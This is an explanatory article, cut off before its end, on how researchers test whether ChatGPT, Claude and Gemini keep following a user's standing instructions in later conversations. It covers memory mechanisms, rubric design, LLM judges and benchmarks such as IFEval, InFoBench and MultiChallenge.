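# Testing whether a chatbot follows an instruction given in an earlier conversation

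## What a standing instruction is and how it reaches a later conversation

A standing instruction is one that a user gives a chatbot once and expects it to follow in later conversations, until the user changes or withdraws it. Examples are "Never use bullet points" and "give costs by category when I ask about budgets". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all offer ways to store such instructions, and researchers have built tests of whether chatbots still follow them later. A chatbot can fail such a test either because its software does not pass the instruction on to the next conversation, or because the language model (the program that writes the replies) receives the instruction but does not follow it.

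The bullet-point rule concerns format and applies to every reply, while the budget rule concerns content and applies only under a certain condition, called its trigger. A reply about French verbs can neither follow nor break the budget rule unless it also lists the cost of textbooks.

A session is one conversation, from opening a new chat to leaving it. The user states the rule in one session. In a later session, the tester asks a probe, a question that should trigger the instructed behaviour without mentioning the instruction. For the budget rule, the probe could be "Can you draw up a budget for a week in Lisbon?" The tester also writes down the expected compliance, a short description of what the reply must contain or avoid. In this example, the reply must list costs under separate categories such as flights, hotel and food.

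A good probe is a question the chatbot would probably answer differently without the rule. "What is the capital of Peru?" is useless for testing the bullet-point rule, because hardly any chatbot would answer it with a list anyway. "What should I pack for a week's hiking?" is much better. The budget rule has a milder form of the same problem. A chatbot may well split a budget into categories unprompted, so a good reply is weak evidence that the rule reached the later conversation.

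### Instructions, preferences and facts

"Always do X" is an instruction, "I like X" is a preference, and "I live in Lyon" is a fact. People mix all three when they talk to chatbots, but each needs a different test.

An instruction specifies what a later reply should look like, so a tester can take the expected behavior almost directly from its wording. A preference is less specific. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food. ChatGPT may take that into account when the user next asks what to have for lunch. "May" seems the right word, since a reply that suggests soup is not wrong, and a tester has to judge whether using the preference would have made the answer better. A fact matters only when a question depends on it. If the user has said they live in Lyon, the tester can ask "Which city do I live in?" and compare the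 reply with the known answer, or ask for a good Saturday market and check whether the suggestions are near Lyon.

Asking a chatbot what it was instructed to do is a poor way to test whether it follows the instruction. A chatbot that can correctly repeat "you asked me never to use bullet points" may still use them in the same reply.

The products mix the three. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* lists "Always give me vegetarian recipes" next to "Remember that I don't own a car" as things a user might ask Gemini to remember. Borderline wordings are also common. Google's *Customize Gemini in Workspace's responses with your instructions*, which covers Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office programs, gives this example of a phrase that Gemini automatically saves as an instruction: "In the future, remember that I prefer summaries in a list format." It is worded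 partly as a preference, though most people who typed it would expect Gemini to obey it. A tester has to decide whether to treat it as a preference or an instruction before scoring anything.

### How text gets from one session into the next

A language model carries nothing over from one session to the next by itself. When a user opens a new chat, the model receives whatever text the product puts into its input, and anything that looks like memory comes from text that the product has kept and supplied again. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a benchmark for the harmful side effects of stored memories, write the simplest arrangement out in symbols. The memory store is a set of statements about the user, M = {m₁, …, mₙ}. The user asks a new question q. The product builds the prompt

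p = [M ‖ q],

where ‖ means joining the two texts end to end, and the model generates its reply from p. In this arrangement a rule from an earlier session can affect the reply only if it is somewhere in M.

Here the whole memory store is added to every conversation. Users have extracted the hidden opening text of commercial chatbots, and Pulipaka and colleagues interpret these extracts as evidence that the products usually add a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The companies' help pages in late 2026 describe much more selection, with the amount depending on the route by which memories reach the conversation.

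The most direct route is custom instructions, a field in the settings where the user types the rule. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the text applies immediately to all chats and can be up to 1,500 characters long on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. Claude's field, "Instructions for Claude", applies to all of a user's conversations, according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features*. Gemini has "Instructions for Gemini", but Google's *Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini determines whether custom instructions, past chats or information from connected apps could be helpful for a given prompt. If that is literally how it works, even a rule meant for every reply must first pass a relevance check, and "never use bullet points" might not seem relevant to a question about hiking gear.

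OpenAI's programming interface (API) does not support custom instructions. For a similar effect, OpenAI refers developers to the system message, a block of text placed before the conversation. A researcher who runs thousands of probes through the API is therefore testing an imitation of custom instructions, not the ChatGPT app itself.

With **saved memories**, the user states the rule in ordinary conversation and the product stores it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two current versions, a legacy list of individual memory items and an improved memory that continually updates a broader summary. Some users can switch between them. A tester can look up a rule in the list, but the summary is a rewrite, and OpenAI warns that the version shown to the user is a high-level view that may omit details.

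According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves memory as a set of topics during a conversation, and the user can also tell it to "remember this". A small number of organisations still have the older version, which summarises chats and updates the summary every 24 hours. Opening the second session ten minutes after the first would be a fair test of the new version but not of the old one, which probably wouldn't have updated its summary yet.

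Gemini users can ask the app to remember something mid-chat, and it stores the request with their other saved information. Since November 2026, the app has also offered an editable summary of what it remembers. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the summary was officially limited to adult subscribers in the United States. Google's office programs separately store up to 1,000 instructions, and users can add one with a phrase such as "from now on". Google extended these instructions to more programs in September (Google, *Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). They do not sync with the Gemini app, so a rule that a user gives in Gmail will not appear there.

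**Search over past chats.** The product can also leave the rule in the old transcript and search for it when needed. Claude does this on paid plans when the user prompts it to, and shows each search as a step in the chat. The technique is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds stored passages that match a query and adds them to the model's input. ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, but OpenAI says it searches them only when relevant context is likely to improve the answer. Gemini's equivalent began reaching free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026).

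Search probably suits the budget rule better than the bullet-point rule, because a question about a Lisbon budget shares its subject with the old conversation about budgets. A search by subject is unlikely to find a remark about bullet points when the user asks about hiking gear. OpenAI implicitly acknowledges this limit by advising users to put anything they want ChatGPT "to always keep in mind" into saved memories.

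**Project instructions.** A project is a folder of chats with its own instructions and files. In Claude, project instructions apply only to chats within that project. Anthropic contradicts itself on whether free users get project instructions. Vonk's *Which AI assistant?* (2026) describes the same arrangement for ChatGPT. Gemini's counterpart is the notebook, for which users can set format and tone (Google, *Create and use notebooks in Gemini Apps*).

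When a user states a rule in a project chat, Claude saves it to the project's memory. Anthropic notes that Claude can also refer to that memory in chats outside projects unless the user turns the sharing off. A rule stated in a project chat can therefore reach different conversations than the same rule typed into the project's instruction field.

**The whole history.** A product could put every earlier conversation into the input, so the rule couldn't be lost in a saving step. But inputs have a maximum length, long ones take more computation to process, and the rule becomes one sentence among thousands. The nearest case among the three products is again the Gemini notebook. 9to5Google (2026) quotes Google as promising to "consider all chats" in a notebook when responding. The quote doesn't specify whether the model receives the full text of those chats or only passages picked from them.

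### Four places to lose a rule

A rule stated in one conversation affects a later one only if the product saves it, keeps its wording accurate, and supplies it at the right moment, and the model then acts on it. Anthropic has documented all four steps in unusual detail for its programming tool, Claude Code, which starts each session with an empty input and then loads instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes.

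The first stage is saving, which is selective. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* says that Claude does not save something every session but decides what would be useful in a future conversation. By default, the Claude chat app stores nothing on health, religion, politics and similar subjects, so an ordinary standing instruction such as "Leave gluten out of any recipe, I have an allergy" may never be saved. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will remember if the user switches sensitive topics on.

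A rule can also change meaning when the note containing it is shortened. Claude Code keeps an index of its notes, and when the index nears its size limit, the tool reminds Claude to shorten it by keeping each entry to one line and merging or dropping stale entries. Suppose "give costs by category when I ask about budgets" becomes "user likes detailed budgets". The trigger is still there, but the categories are gone and the instruction has become a preference. A model that later receives this note and produces a long, detailed budget without categories is doing what the note suggests.

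A correctly worded rule can be stored and still never reach the model. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index at the start of a session, whichever limit comes first. Fuller notes are in separate files that Claude opens on demand. In chat apps, a user's settings can also keep a rule from reaching the model. Turning off Personal Intelligence for a Gemini chat removes both past chats and instructions from that chat, according to Google. A tester who overlooks such a setting will record a failure that the model did not cause.

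Finally, the model can have the correctly worded rule in its context and still write a bulleted list. Anthropic says that Claude treats the instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration", and that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially when instructions are vague or conflict. For an action that must or must not happen, Anthropic tells users to write a hook, a command that the software runs at a fixed point whatever the model does. No similar mechanism is available for the tone or content of a budget.

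Those statements are about Claude Code, but it seems safe to expect the same of the chat app, since in both cases the rule is just text in the model's input. A similar warning from Anthropic to government customers also supports this. It says that if two of their organisation-wide preferences, which accompany every message, contradict each other, Claude may not follow either one reliably. As a remedy in Claude Code, Anthropic recommends writing instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly".

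These losses look the same to a user, who sees a budget without categories and cannot tell whether the product never saved the rule, garbled it, left it out of the new conversation, or supplied it to a model that didn't follow it. Claude Code has a command that lists which instruction files have loaded, so a user can tell whether a file was left out or was loaded but not followed. The chat apps offer less information. ChatGPT may show the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI cautions that they may not include every factor. Gemini adds a label when it has used saved information, but Google says the label is sometimes wrong.

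## From 2023: splitting one instruction into separate checks

Testers can't look for where a rule got lost until they decide whether the reply broke it, which is often not obvious. For example, the chatbot might answer the Lisbon probe with separate figures for flights and hotel, but group food, museums and trams as "everything else, about €400". One tester may say this follows the budget rule, another may say it mostly does, and a third may object that "everything else" is not a category.

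Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *INFOBENCH*, measured how much people disagree over such marks. Three language-processing experts gave each reply an overall mark from 1 to 5, for 50 instructions and five models. The researchers then compared the replies to each instruction in pairs and checked whether the experts agreed on which was better, or that they tied. The experts' kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.284. When the same experts instead answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each reply, kappa rose to 0.532. The gain is large, though part of it may come from the order of work, since the experts always gave the overall mark first and already knew the replies when they reached the questions.

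Each of those questions is a criterion, a requirement that a tester can check separately. The list of criteria for one probe is its rubric. Researchers also call criteria requirements, constraints or predicates. Nearly all the work in this section puts the instruction and the request in the same message, so it doesn't test memory. It does provide a way to score the reply, which a tester needs however the instruction reached the model.

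### Instructions that a program can check

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, removed human judgement from the scoring. Their benchmark, IFEval, contains only instructions that a short program can verify, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or a required closing phrase. It has 25 types of instruction and 541 prompts. To make the prompts, the researchers added one to three random instructions to an ordinary request, used a language model to remove contradictory combinations and reword the rest, and then edited the results by hand.

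"Never use bullet points" would fit easily into this scheme, because a program can look for lines that begin with a bullet mark. The budget rule would be harder to fit, because a program that searched for the words "flights" and "hotel" could miss a budget with the headings "Getting there" and "Where to sleep", which is also split by category.

Even the simple checks go wrong at the edges. One of the researchers' examples is an instruction to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". A model may write exactly that sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold text then spoil an exact match. IFEval therefore has two scores. Strict matching checks the reply as it stands. Loose matching checks eight versions of it and passes the reply if any version passes:

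loose(reply, instruction) = 1 if strict(T(reply), instruction) = 1 for at least one T.

The eight versions T come from applying every combination of three edits, including none. The edits remove the asterisks, drop the first line (often "Sure, here it is:") and drop the last line ("Hope it helps.").

Loose matching passes some replies that break the instruction. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a reply that exceeds a word limit may fit once its first line is removed. The problem could be worse for the bullet-point rule, because loose matching removes asterisks, which many models use as bullets. Testers should probably keep strict matching for that rule.

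IFEval also measures success in two ways. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual instructions that the model followed, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it followed every instruction. Under strict matching, GPT-4 scored 83.57% on instructions and 76.89% on prompts. Loose matching raised the prompt-level score only to 79.30%, so switching between instructions and prompts changed the score more than loosening the match did.

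Those scores are now out of date. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) described IFEval as quickly saturated, with many leading models scoring above 80%, including some small ones with as few as 2 billion parameters. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model using checkers of this kind as the reward, which raised its IFEval score from 81.1 to 92.2. Their replacement, IFBench, has 58 new types of constraint that a program can still check, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. In mid-2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. They are probably right, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so overfitting may not explain the whole drop.

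Recent papers still use IFEval. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports it alongside IFBench, and *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, gives strict and loose scores at both levels. But a high IFEval score no longer distinguishes good models from each other.

Training a model against program checks can make its replies less useful, which matters for anyone writing a test. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained on checkers tend to prioritize the constraint. The 8-billion-parameter model that gained 11 points on IFEval fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general reply quality. Similarly, a chatbot that answers "Boots." to the question about a week's hiking follows the bullet-point rule but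 doesn't give a useful answer. The *Jais 2* evaluation partly guards against this by giving zero to any reply that is incoherent or in the wrong language, whatever else it gets right.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, also scores how well the model does the task. Models draft a document from an outline, and each constraint applies to one section. For example, the history section might have to be in German and mention certain facts. Content makes up most of the score, and a well-formatted but empty document scores close to zero. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on these tasks. On tasks without an outline, where every constraint applies to the whole reply, it averaged 0.71, and none of the 17 models exceeded 0.85 on either set of such tasks. The results without an outline are more relevant to a standing instruction like "Never use bullet points", which also applies to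 the whole reply.

### Yes-or-no questions for the rest

Most of what people ask for is beyond a simple program. InFoBench, the benchmark that Qin and colleagues built, has 500 instructions, which the researchers split into 2,250 yes-or-no questions about content, style, language, format and number. A small deviation is enough for a "no". The score is the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

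DRFR = (sum of all rᵢⱼ) / (sum of all mᵢ).

Here rᵢⱼ is 1 if the reply meets requirement j of instruction i and 0 if it does not, and mᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction i.

Two of the benchmark's own instructions show how this works. One asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and has three questions: is it a questionnaire, is it for hotel guests, and would it help them? The other asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews from ten customers, five positive and five negative, each starting with "CUSTOMER" and a number, followed by a two-sentence summary. It has eight questions. Suppose a model writes a good questionnaire, but one of its reviews has two sentences and its summary has three. It then meets 3 of 3 requirements on the first instruction and 6 of 8 on the second:

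DRFR = (3 + 6) / (3 + 8) = 9/11 ≈ 0.82.

All-or-nothing scoring, which passes a reply only if it meets every requirement, gives 1 out of 2, or 0.50. A third option is to average the share of requirements met for each instruction, which gives (1 + 0.75) / 2 ≈ 0.88. The DRFR is lower because it counts every requirement equally, so the longer instruction, which scored 0.75, has more weight.

Scoring a reply by the share of criteria it meets gives partial credit, which is better for finding out what a model gets wrong. All-or-nothing scoring is often closer to what the user cares about, because a recipe with bacon is unlikely to satisfy someone who asked for vegetarian recipes, even if it meets four criteria out of five.

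The two kinds of score can also give quite different impressions of the same model. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same instructions in six languages. GPT-4o met 93.6% of requirements in English and 90.8% in Swahili, but the share of instructions on which it met every requirement fell from 76.9% to 65.6%.

Experts wrote or adapted the InFoBench instructions, but people using a chatbot write differently. In *LLM Self-Correction with DECRIM*, Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) built RealInstruct, a benchmark based on a public collection of conversations between users and AI assistants. They estimate that about 30% of real requests contain at least one constraint. Their test set has 302 instructions with 1,055 constraints, which GPT-4 extracted and people checked. Only 6.3% of these constraints match any of IFEval's 25 types, and 11 of those types never occur.

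In an example from Ferraz and colleagues, a user asked for a mean, funny Twitter post with no hashtags, and all four models added hashtags. Over the whole test set, GPT-4 met 91.9% of constraints but met every constraint in only 78.8% of instructions. RealInstruct uses real users' wording, but it keeps only the first message of each conversation, so it contains no rules that a user stated earlier and expected to last.

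### What makes a good criterion

Each criterion should cover only one requirement. *DIALEVAL* (Basta and Kaafar, 2026) describes a system in which one language model splits an instruction into criteria and another applies them. Its first rule is that each criterion must be indivisible. Li and colleagues give an example of a divisible criterion, "Maintain a neutral but informative tone". A reply can be neutral but uninformative, and then neither yes nor no is the right answer.

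A tester should also be able to judge each criterion without looking at the others, and no criterion should follow from another. For the Lisbon budget, a short rubric could be:

- The reply puts costs under at least two named categories.
- No cost in the reply stands outside a named category.

The reply with "everything else, about €400" passes the first criterion. Whether it passes the second depends on whether "everything else" counts as a category, so the three testers still disagree, but only about one narrow question that they can settle before scoring. Adding "The reply contains costs" would be a mistake, because the first criterion already implies it and a reply without costs would be penalized twice for the same omission. "It does so clearly" is also a bad criterion, because nobody can tell what "it" refers to without reading the rest of the list.

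InFoBench itself is not strict about this. In the hotel example, one question is whether the text includes hotel reviews and the next is whether it includes exactly ten. Three of the eight questions concern the summary, so leaving it out loses three points, while making it one sentence too long loses one. That may be a fair penalty, but it depends on how somebody happened to split the instruction. A tester who uses partial credit should at least choose the weights deliberately.

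Lastly, each criterion must come from the instruction, not from the evaluator's taste. A criterion that requires a total at the bottom of the budget is wrong because the user never asked for one, even though a total would make the budget more useful. "The reply gives a figure for flights" is also wrong, because the user mentioned flights only as an example of a category and may be going by train.

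Language models that write rubrics usually stay within this limit. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the requirements for XIFBench, then asked two annotators to check those for 60 instructions. The annotators found that 99.8% of the requirements were explicitly stated in the instruction and 95.9% were indivisible. The list was complete for 93.3% of the instructions (56 of 60). A missing criterion is the hardest fault to notice because no reply loses a point for failing to meet it.

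Basta and Kaafar's own worked example shows that a rubric can be flawed even when the rules for writing it are right. The instruction asks for a first-person sentence to be rewritten in the third person with the same meaning, and adds that "you can paraphrase it or expand it" to improve it. Their system turned this option into a requirement, "Includes acceptable paraphrasing or expansion". It also added a fourth criterion that it labelled as dependent on two others, despite the rule that criteria be independent. GPT-4 changed the pronouns, kept the meaning and left the rest alone. It scored 0.50, although most people would probably accept its reply.

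Such additions can ruin a test. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded reports on security problems that they had planted in made-up computer systems, so they knew which reports were correct. Six checks written by hand passed 95.8% of the correct reports. Twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4.2%, mostly because they required things that weren't part of the task, such as advice on how to fix a problem. Both sets rejected every flawed report. Replacing the judge with another Claude model hardly changed these results.

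When Asgari and colleagues asked a model to review the hand-written checks for gaps and ambiguity, it added requirements of its own, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. The checks were for reports, not replies to a user's rule, but a model seems at least as likely to add sensible extra requirements when the task is a holiday budget.

### Program checks against judges

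A judge is a language model that reads a reply and decides whether it meets a criterion. Unlike a simple program, it can assess tone, meaning or whether "Where to sleep" is a category. A program costs little to run, gives the same answer every time and counts words correctly. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested ways of improving rubrics on three datasets, including having a model look for criteria that a program could check instead of the judge. The model found none among 75. So for most open-ended criteria, the practical alternative to a judge is a person.

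Having people assess replies is slow and expensive. In the InFoBench study, three experts needed 24 hours of work, at an estimated cost of $1,416, to assess the replies to 50 instructions. GPT-4 took one hour and cost $19.40. Its answers matched the experts' majority vote 89% of the time, compared with 84% for crowd workers.

Many benchmarks use both methods. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (Purpura, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used programs to check format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini to judge eight constraints on meaning and accuracy. The program checks showed that DeepSeek-R1 8B followed an instruction to arrange the text in lists with dashes in only 7% of replies, a failure that its 77% average over all formatting constraints would have hidden. Llama 3.3 70B followed the same instruction in 99% of replies.

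Two experts then assessed 250 replies. The judge's agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts' agreement with each other was 0.94. Purpura and colleagues call this a high degree of reliability but do not name the statistic. If it is the share of matching verdicts, the judge disagreed with each expert on about 18% of replies, about three times as often as the experts disagreed with each other.

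The largest comparison, *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026), tested 22 judge models on 842 instructions with labels from people. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge misses cases or raises false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the 22, scored 0.909 at recognising criteria that a reply met, but only 0.681 at recognising criteria that it broke. A separate group of people scored 0.923 and 0.744.

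| Study | Judge | Measure | Judge against people | People against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | GPT-4 | Accuracy against experts' majority vote | 89% | – |
| Ferraz and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Kappa | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Share of verdicts that annotators accepted | 94.7% | – |
| Purpura and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | "Agreement", statistic not named | 0.82 and 0.83 | 0.94 |
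| Wen and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | F1 on broken criteria | 0.681 | 0.744 |
| Goldstein and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | F1 | 0.73 | – |

The rows use different measures, and the highest figures are not the most convincing. In the data that Ferraz and colleagues used to test their judges, replies met 81.4% of the constraints, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have been right that often. They therefore preferred kappa and F1 to plain accuracy. The XIFBench annotators saw GPT-4o's notes and decided whether to accept its verdicts, which probably made them more inclined to agree with it.

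Basta and Kaafar report 90.38% accuracy for DIALEVAL, but they compare only the overall share of criteria that the person and the system each found to be met. If a person finds the first of two criteria met and the second broken, and the system finds the reverse, both scores are 0.5, which counts as perfect agreement. Their idea of adjusting strictness to the kind of criterion is more useful. A judge should accept a paraphrase when the criterion concerns content, but should reject "approximately 42" when the user asked for the number 42.

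Judges probably err more often in the model's favour. Wen and colleagues identify missed violations as the main weakness. Basta and Kaafar found that on hard instructions the InFoBench judge wrongly passed about two criteria for each one it wrongly failed. The figures from Purpura and colleagues may contain the same error, since their judge gave marks from 1 to 10 and they counted any mark from the halfway point up as a pass. For six of the eight constraints, the judge passed more than 92% of every model's replies, so either those constraints were easy or the judge was lenient.

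In the study by Wen and colleagues, judges did best on numbers and format, which a program can often check, and worst on style and on whether a response fit a described situation. People also find some of these criteria hard to judge. The two crowd workers in the RealInstruct study reached a kappa of only 0.44 with each other, so part of the gap between judges and people comes from criteria that have no clear answer.

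### Whether finer criteria make judging more reliable

The most relevant evidence for standing instructions again comes from Wen and colleagues, who had judges rank replies either by going through a checklist of constraints or by comparing whole replies and picking the better one. When the instruction was in the same message as the request, the two methods worked about equally well for the stronger judges. For GPT-5 mini, the correlation with people's rankings was 0.523 with the checklist and 0.521 without it. When some of the constraints came from earlier turns of the conversation, the correlation was 0.510 with the checklist and 0.438 without it. With constraints in a system message, the figures were 0.523 and 0.410. The checklist probably helps because a judge without one must first find the rule in the earlier text, and may miss it just as the chatbot did.

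Giving the judge one criterion at a time also helps. Ferraz and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to reason about all the constraints together, and then about each one separately. Its agreement with the human majority (kappa) rose from 0.36 to 0.50, at twice the cost. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), a study of judges for research agents, judges consistently caught more errors when they assessed small parts of a report or work log than when they assessed the whole. Detailed rubrics helped most when the judge was strong enough to apply them.

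For each criterion, a yes or no seems better than a scale. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, compared yes-or-no grading with grading that allowed a middle grade. Agreement between judges and people, measured by F1 score, was about 20 points higher with two grades. Some of that difference arises because a judge and a person are less likely to choose the same grade when there are three options. Still, a middle grade brings back the "mostly followed" rating that splitting the instruction was meant to remove.

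However, *Judge Anything* (2025), which covers images, audio and video as well as text, found that checklists could harm comparisons between two replies, although they generally improved the scoring of single replies. When both replies met the same criteria, the judges tended to rate them as tied, while people still preferred the one that was better overall.

Adding criteria can also make more good replies fail. Asgari and colleagues tested answers and summaries that people had already labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. An overall verdict passed 80.6% of the faithful ones and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones. Three checks passed 77.5% and caught 92.5%, which looks like a good trade. Ten checks passed only 41.2% and caught 95.0%. A reply had to pass every check, so one wrong "no" was enough to fail it. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good replies, and do so independently,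 only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of good replies pass. With partial credit, one wrong "no" among ten would lower a good reply's mark by only a tenth.

Grading without criteria also caused errors. When Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for an overall verdict on the security reports, it passed every report that left out one of the planted problems, because its instructions included nothing about completeness.

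Clearer wording does not necessarily make a judge agree more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, a model rewrote the criteria on which several judges disagreed, without seeing any human verdicts. The judges then agreed more with each other but no more with people. If a tester runs three judges on the budget rubric and gets the same answer from each, the models may simply read "category" the same way.

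The obvious remedy is to test the rubric on replies that people have already marked, which must include good ones. One of the model-written rubrics that Asgari and colleagues tested passed only 5.6% of correct reports, yet it would be 89% accurate on a set of reports with 90% of them flawed. With half of them flawed, its accuracy would be 52%, about the same as chance.

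## From 2024: instructions that must outlast other topics, then a session

In nearly all the tests so far, the user gave the rule and asked the question in the same message, but a standing instruction has to last longer than that. In the simplest case, the user states a rule, moves on to other things and later asks a probe in the same conversation. The model's input still contains everything the user has written, so the product can't have dropped or garbled the rule. The rule can then be lost only at the last of the four places, where the model has it but doesn't act on it.

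### A rule in the first message

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 273 conversations with up to ten turns. The average conversation has five turns and about 1,200 words, which is short compared with what a model can read. The instruction retention category contains 69 conversations in which the user gives a rule in the first message, makes clear that it holds for the whole conversation and never contradicts it.

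Some of these rules set the number of sentences or the use of bullet points, and others restrict content. One user, organising a film festival for children, tells the chatbot never to recommend a film with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Later the user asks for historical films about different cultures and periods. This request tests the rule well, because a chatbot that ignored the rule would probably suggest one or two violent war films.

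Sirdeshmukh and colleagues first gave a judge the whole conversation and the conditions for passing. On instruction retention, it agreed with human raters only 44% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The six models in the study broke the rule in about 71% of these conversations, so a judge that passed every reply would have agreed with the raters about 29% of the time. This judge was probably passing many bad replies.

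The researchers then had people write one yes-or-no question for each conversation, which the judge could answer from the final reply alone. In a conversation from another category, the user mentions a girlfriend's nut allergy and later asks for dessert recipes, and the question is whether any recipe contains nuts. With these questions, agreement on instruction retention rose to 92%.

As with Wen and colleagues' checklists, the judge no longer has to find the rule in the conversation. But the benchmark can't include conversations whose question is too hard for the judge.

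Human raters judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the instruction in 58.6% of the instruction-retention conversations, o1-preview in 34.3%, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 31.4%, Mistral Large in 21.4%, GPT-4o in 14.3% and Llama 3.1 405B in 12.9%. These scores are now dated, and they were low partly by design. The researchers kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it, so the average score could hardly have exceeded 50%, however good the models were.

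Scale Labs later revised the dataset and the judging, then re-ran the benchmark on newer models. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 65.67% across all four categories, followed by the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 with 63.41%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones because of the revisions, but Scale Labs reported that instruction retention was one of the two categories in which models had improved most.

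### Four conditions and five kinds of rule

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, ran a similar test on newer models. They set four conditions for a rule that is meant to last:

- It stays active over several turns.
- It is separate from the task at hand.
- At every point where the tester checks it, at least one acceptable reply exists.
- It binds the model only until the user changes or withdraws it.

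"For the rest of this search, recommend only Spanish restaurants" is a lasting instruction because it applies to every later recommendation in the search, whereas "Find a Spanish restaurant" is finished once the model has answered. If the user later allows French restaurants when no Spanish ones are available, the user has updated the instruction, and the tester must score against the new version.

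The condition about acceptable replies is easy to overlook. If the rule is "Never use bullet points" and the probe is "Give me a bulleted packing list", the model cannot follow both, so the tester learns very little from its reply.

The study covers five kinds of constraint: numerical limits, formats, personas, facts to remember and logical rules, which apply only when some condition holds. The bullet-point rule is a format constraint, and the budget rule is closest to a logical one because it has a trigger. After stating the constraint, the researchers continued the conversation on a related subject without repeating the constraint's wording. Some later questions make the constraint awkward to follow. If every reply must have exactly three bullet points, the user may ask for the pros and cons of each approach.

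Zhu and Yuan checked the replies at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12. Each of seven models received 125 probes, 25 for each kind of constraint. A reply passed only if it both answered the question and respected the constraint.

Most models did well. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed all 125 probes, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.4 passed between 94% and 99%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 90.4%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only 62.4%, accounting for 47 of the study's 79 failures.

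It is harder to tell which kinds of instruction failed most, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of averages. Only one set matches the total of 79 failures. It implies 20 failures on logical rules, 18 on personas, 15 each on numbers and formats, and 11 on facts, out of 175 probes of each kind. In the other set, personas failed almost as rarely as facts. Logical rules failed most and facts least in both sets, which is a mildly bad sign for the budget rule. But more than half of the failures came from Gemini, so the ranking may mostly reflect that one model.

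In one of the failures that Zhu and Yuan report, the rule was "Never recommend any product priced above $50", and GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns later.

The length of the conversation had only a small effect. Models passed 90.9% of probes at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, and Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also saw no trend over ten turns. In a further check limited to numerical, format and logical constraints, the six models other than Gemini followed 94.4% of the constraints at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. All five numerical failures at turn 50 involved counting something in the reply. Models may well miscount at turn 1 too, but the main test has no check earlier than turn 3.

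The results for individual models at turn 50 are unreliable. GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% in that check and DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 83.3%, but in a separate pilot GPT-5.4 scored 82.5% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash 95.0%. The check had only 12 probes per model at each depth, so one reply changes the score by about eight points.

The test may also not closely resemble ordinary use. The paper describes the user as stating the constraint, but the prompt in its appendix puts the constraint in a system message and adds that it applies to every response regardless of topic. A user who mentions bullet points once in passing gives the model a much weaker signal.

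### Facts about the user, and a trial of two products

When a user opens a new chat, the model receives text from earlier chats only if the product supplies it. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, is a benchmark for this situation. It has 500 questions, each with a long history of earlier sessions. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), and a larger version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

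Most of the questions ask for facts. For example, a user mentions in passing that their commute takes 45 minutes each way, and later asks, "How long is my commute to work?" Other questions require adding up details from several sessions, working out dates or noticing that a fact has changed. The reply is either right or wrong, and the user hasn't given the chatbot any instructions about how to answer.

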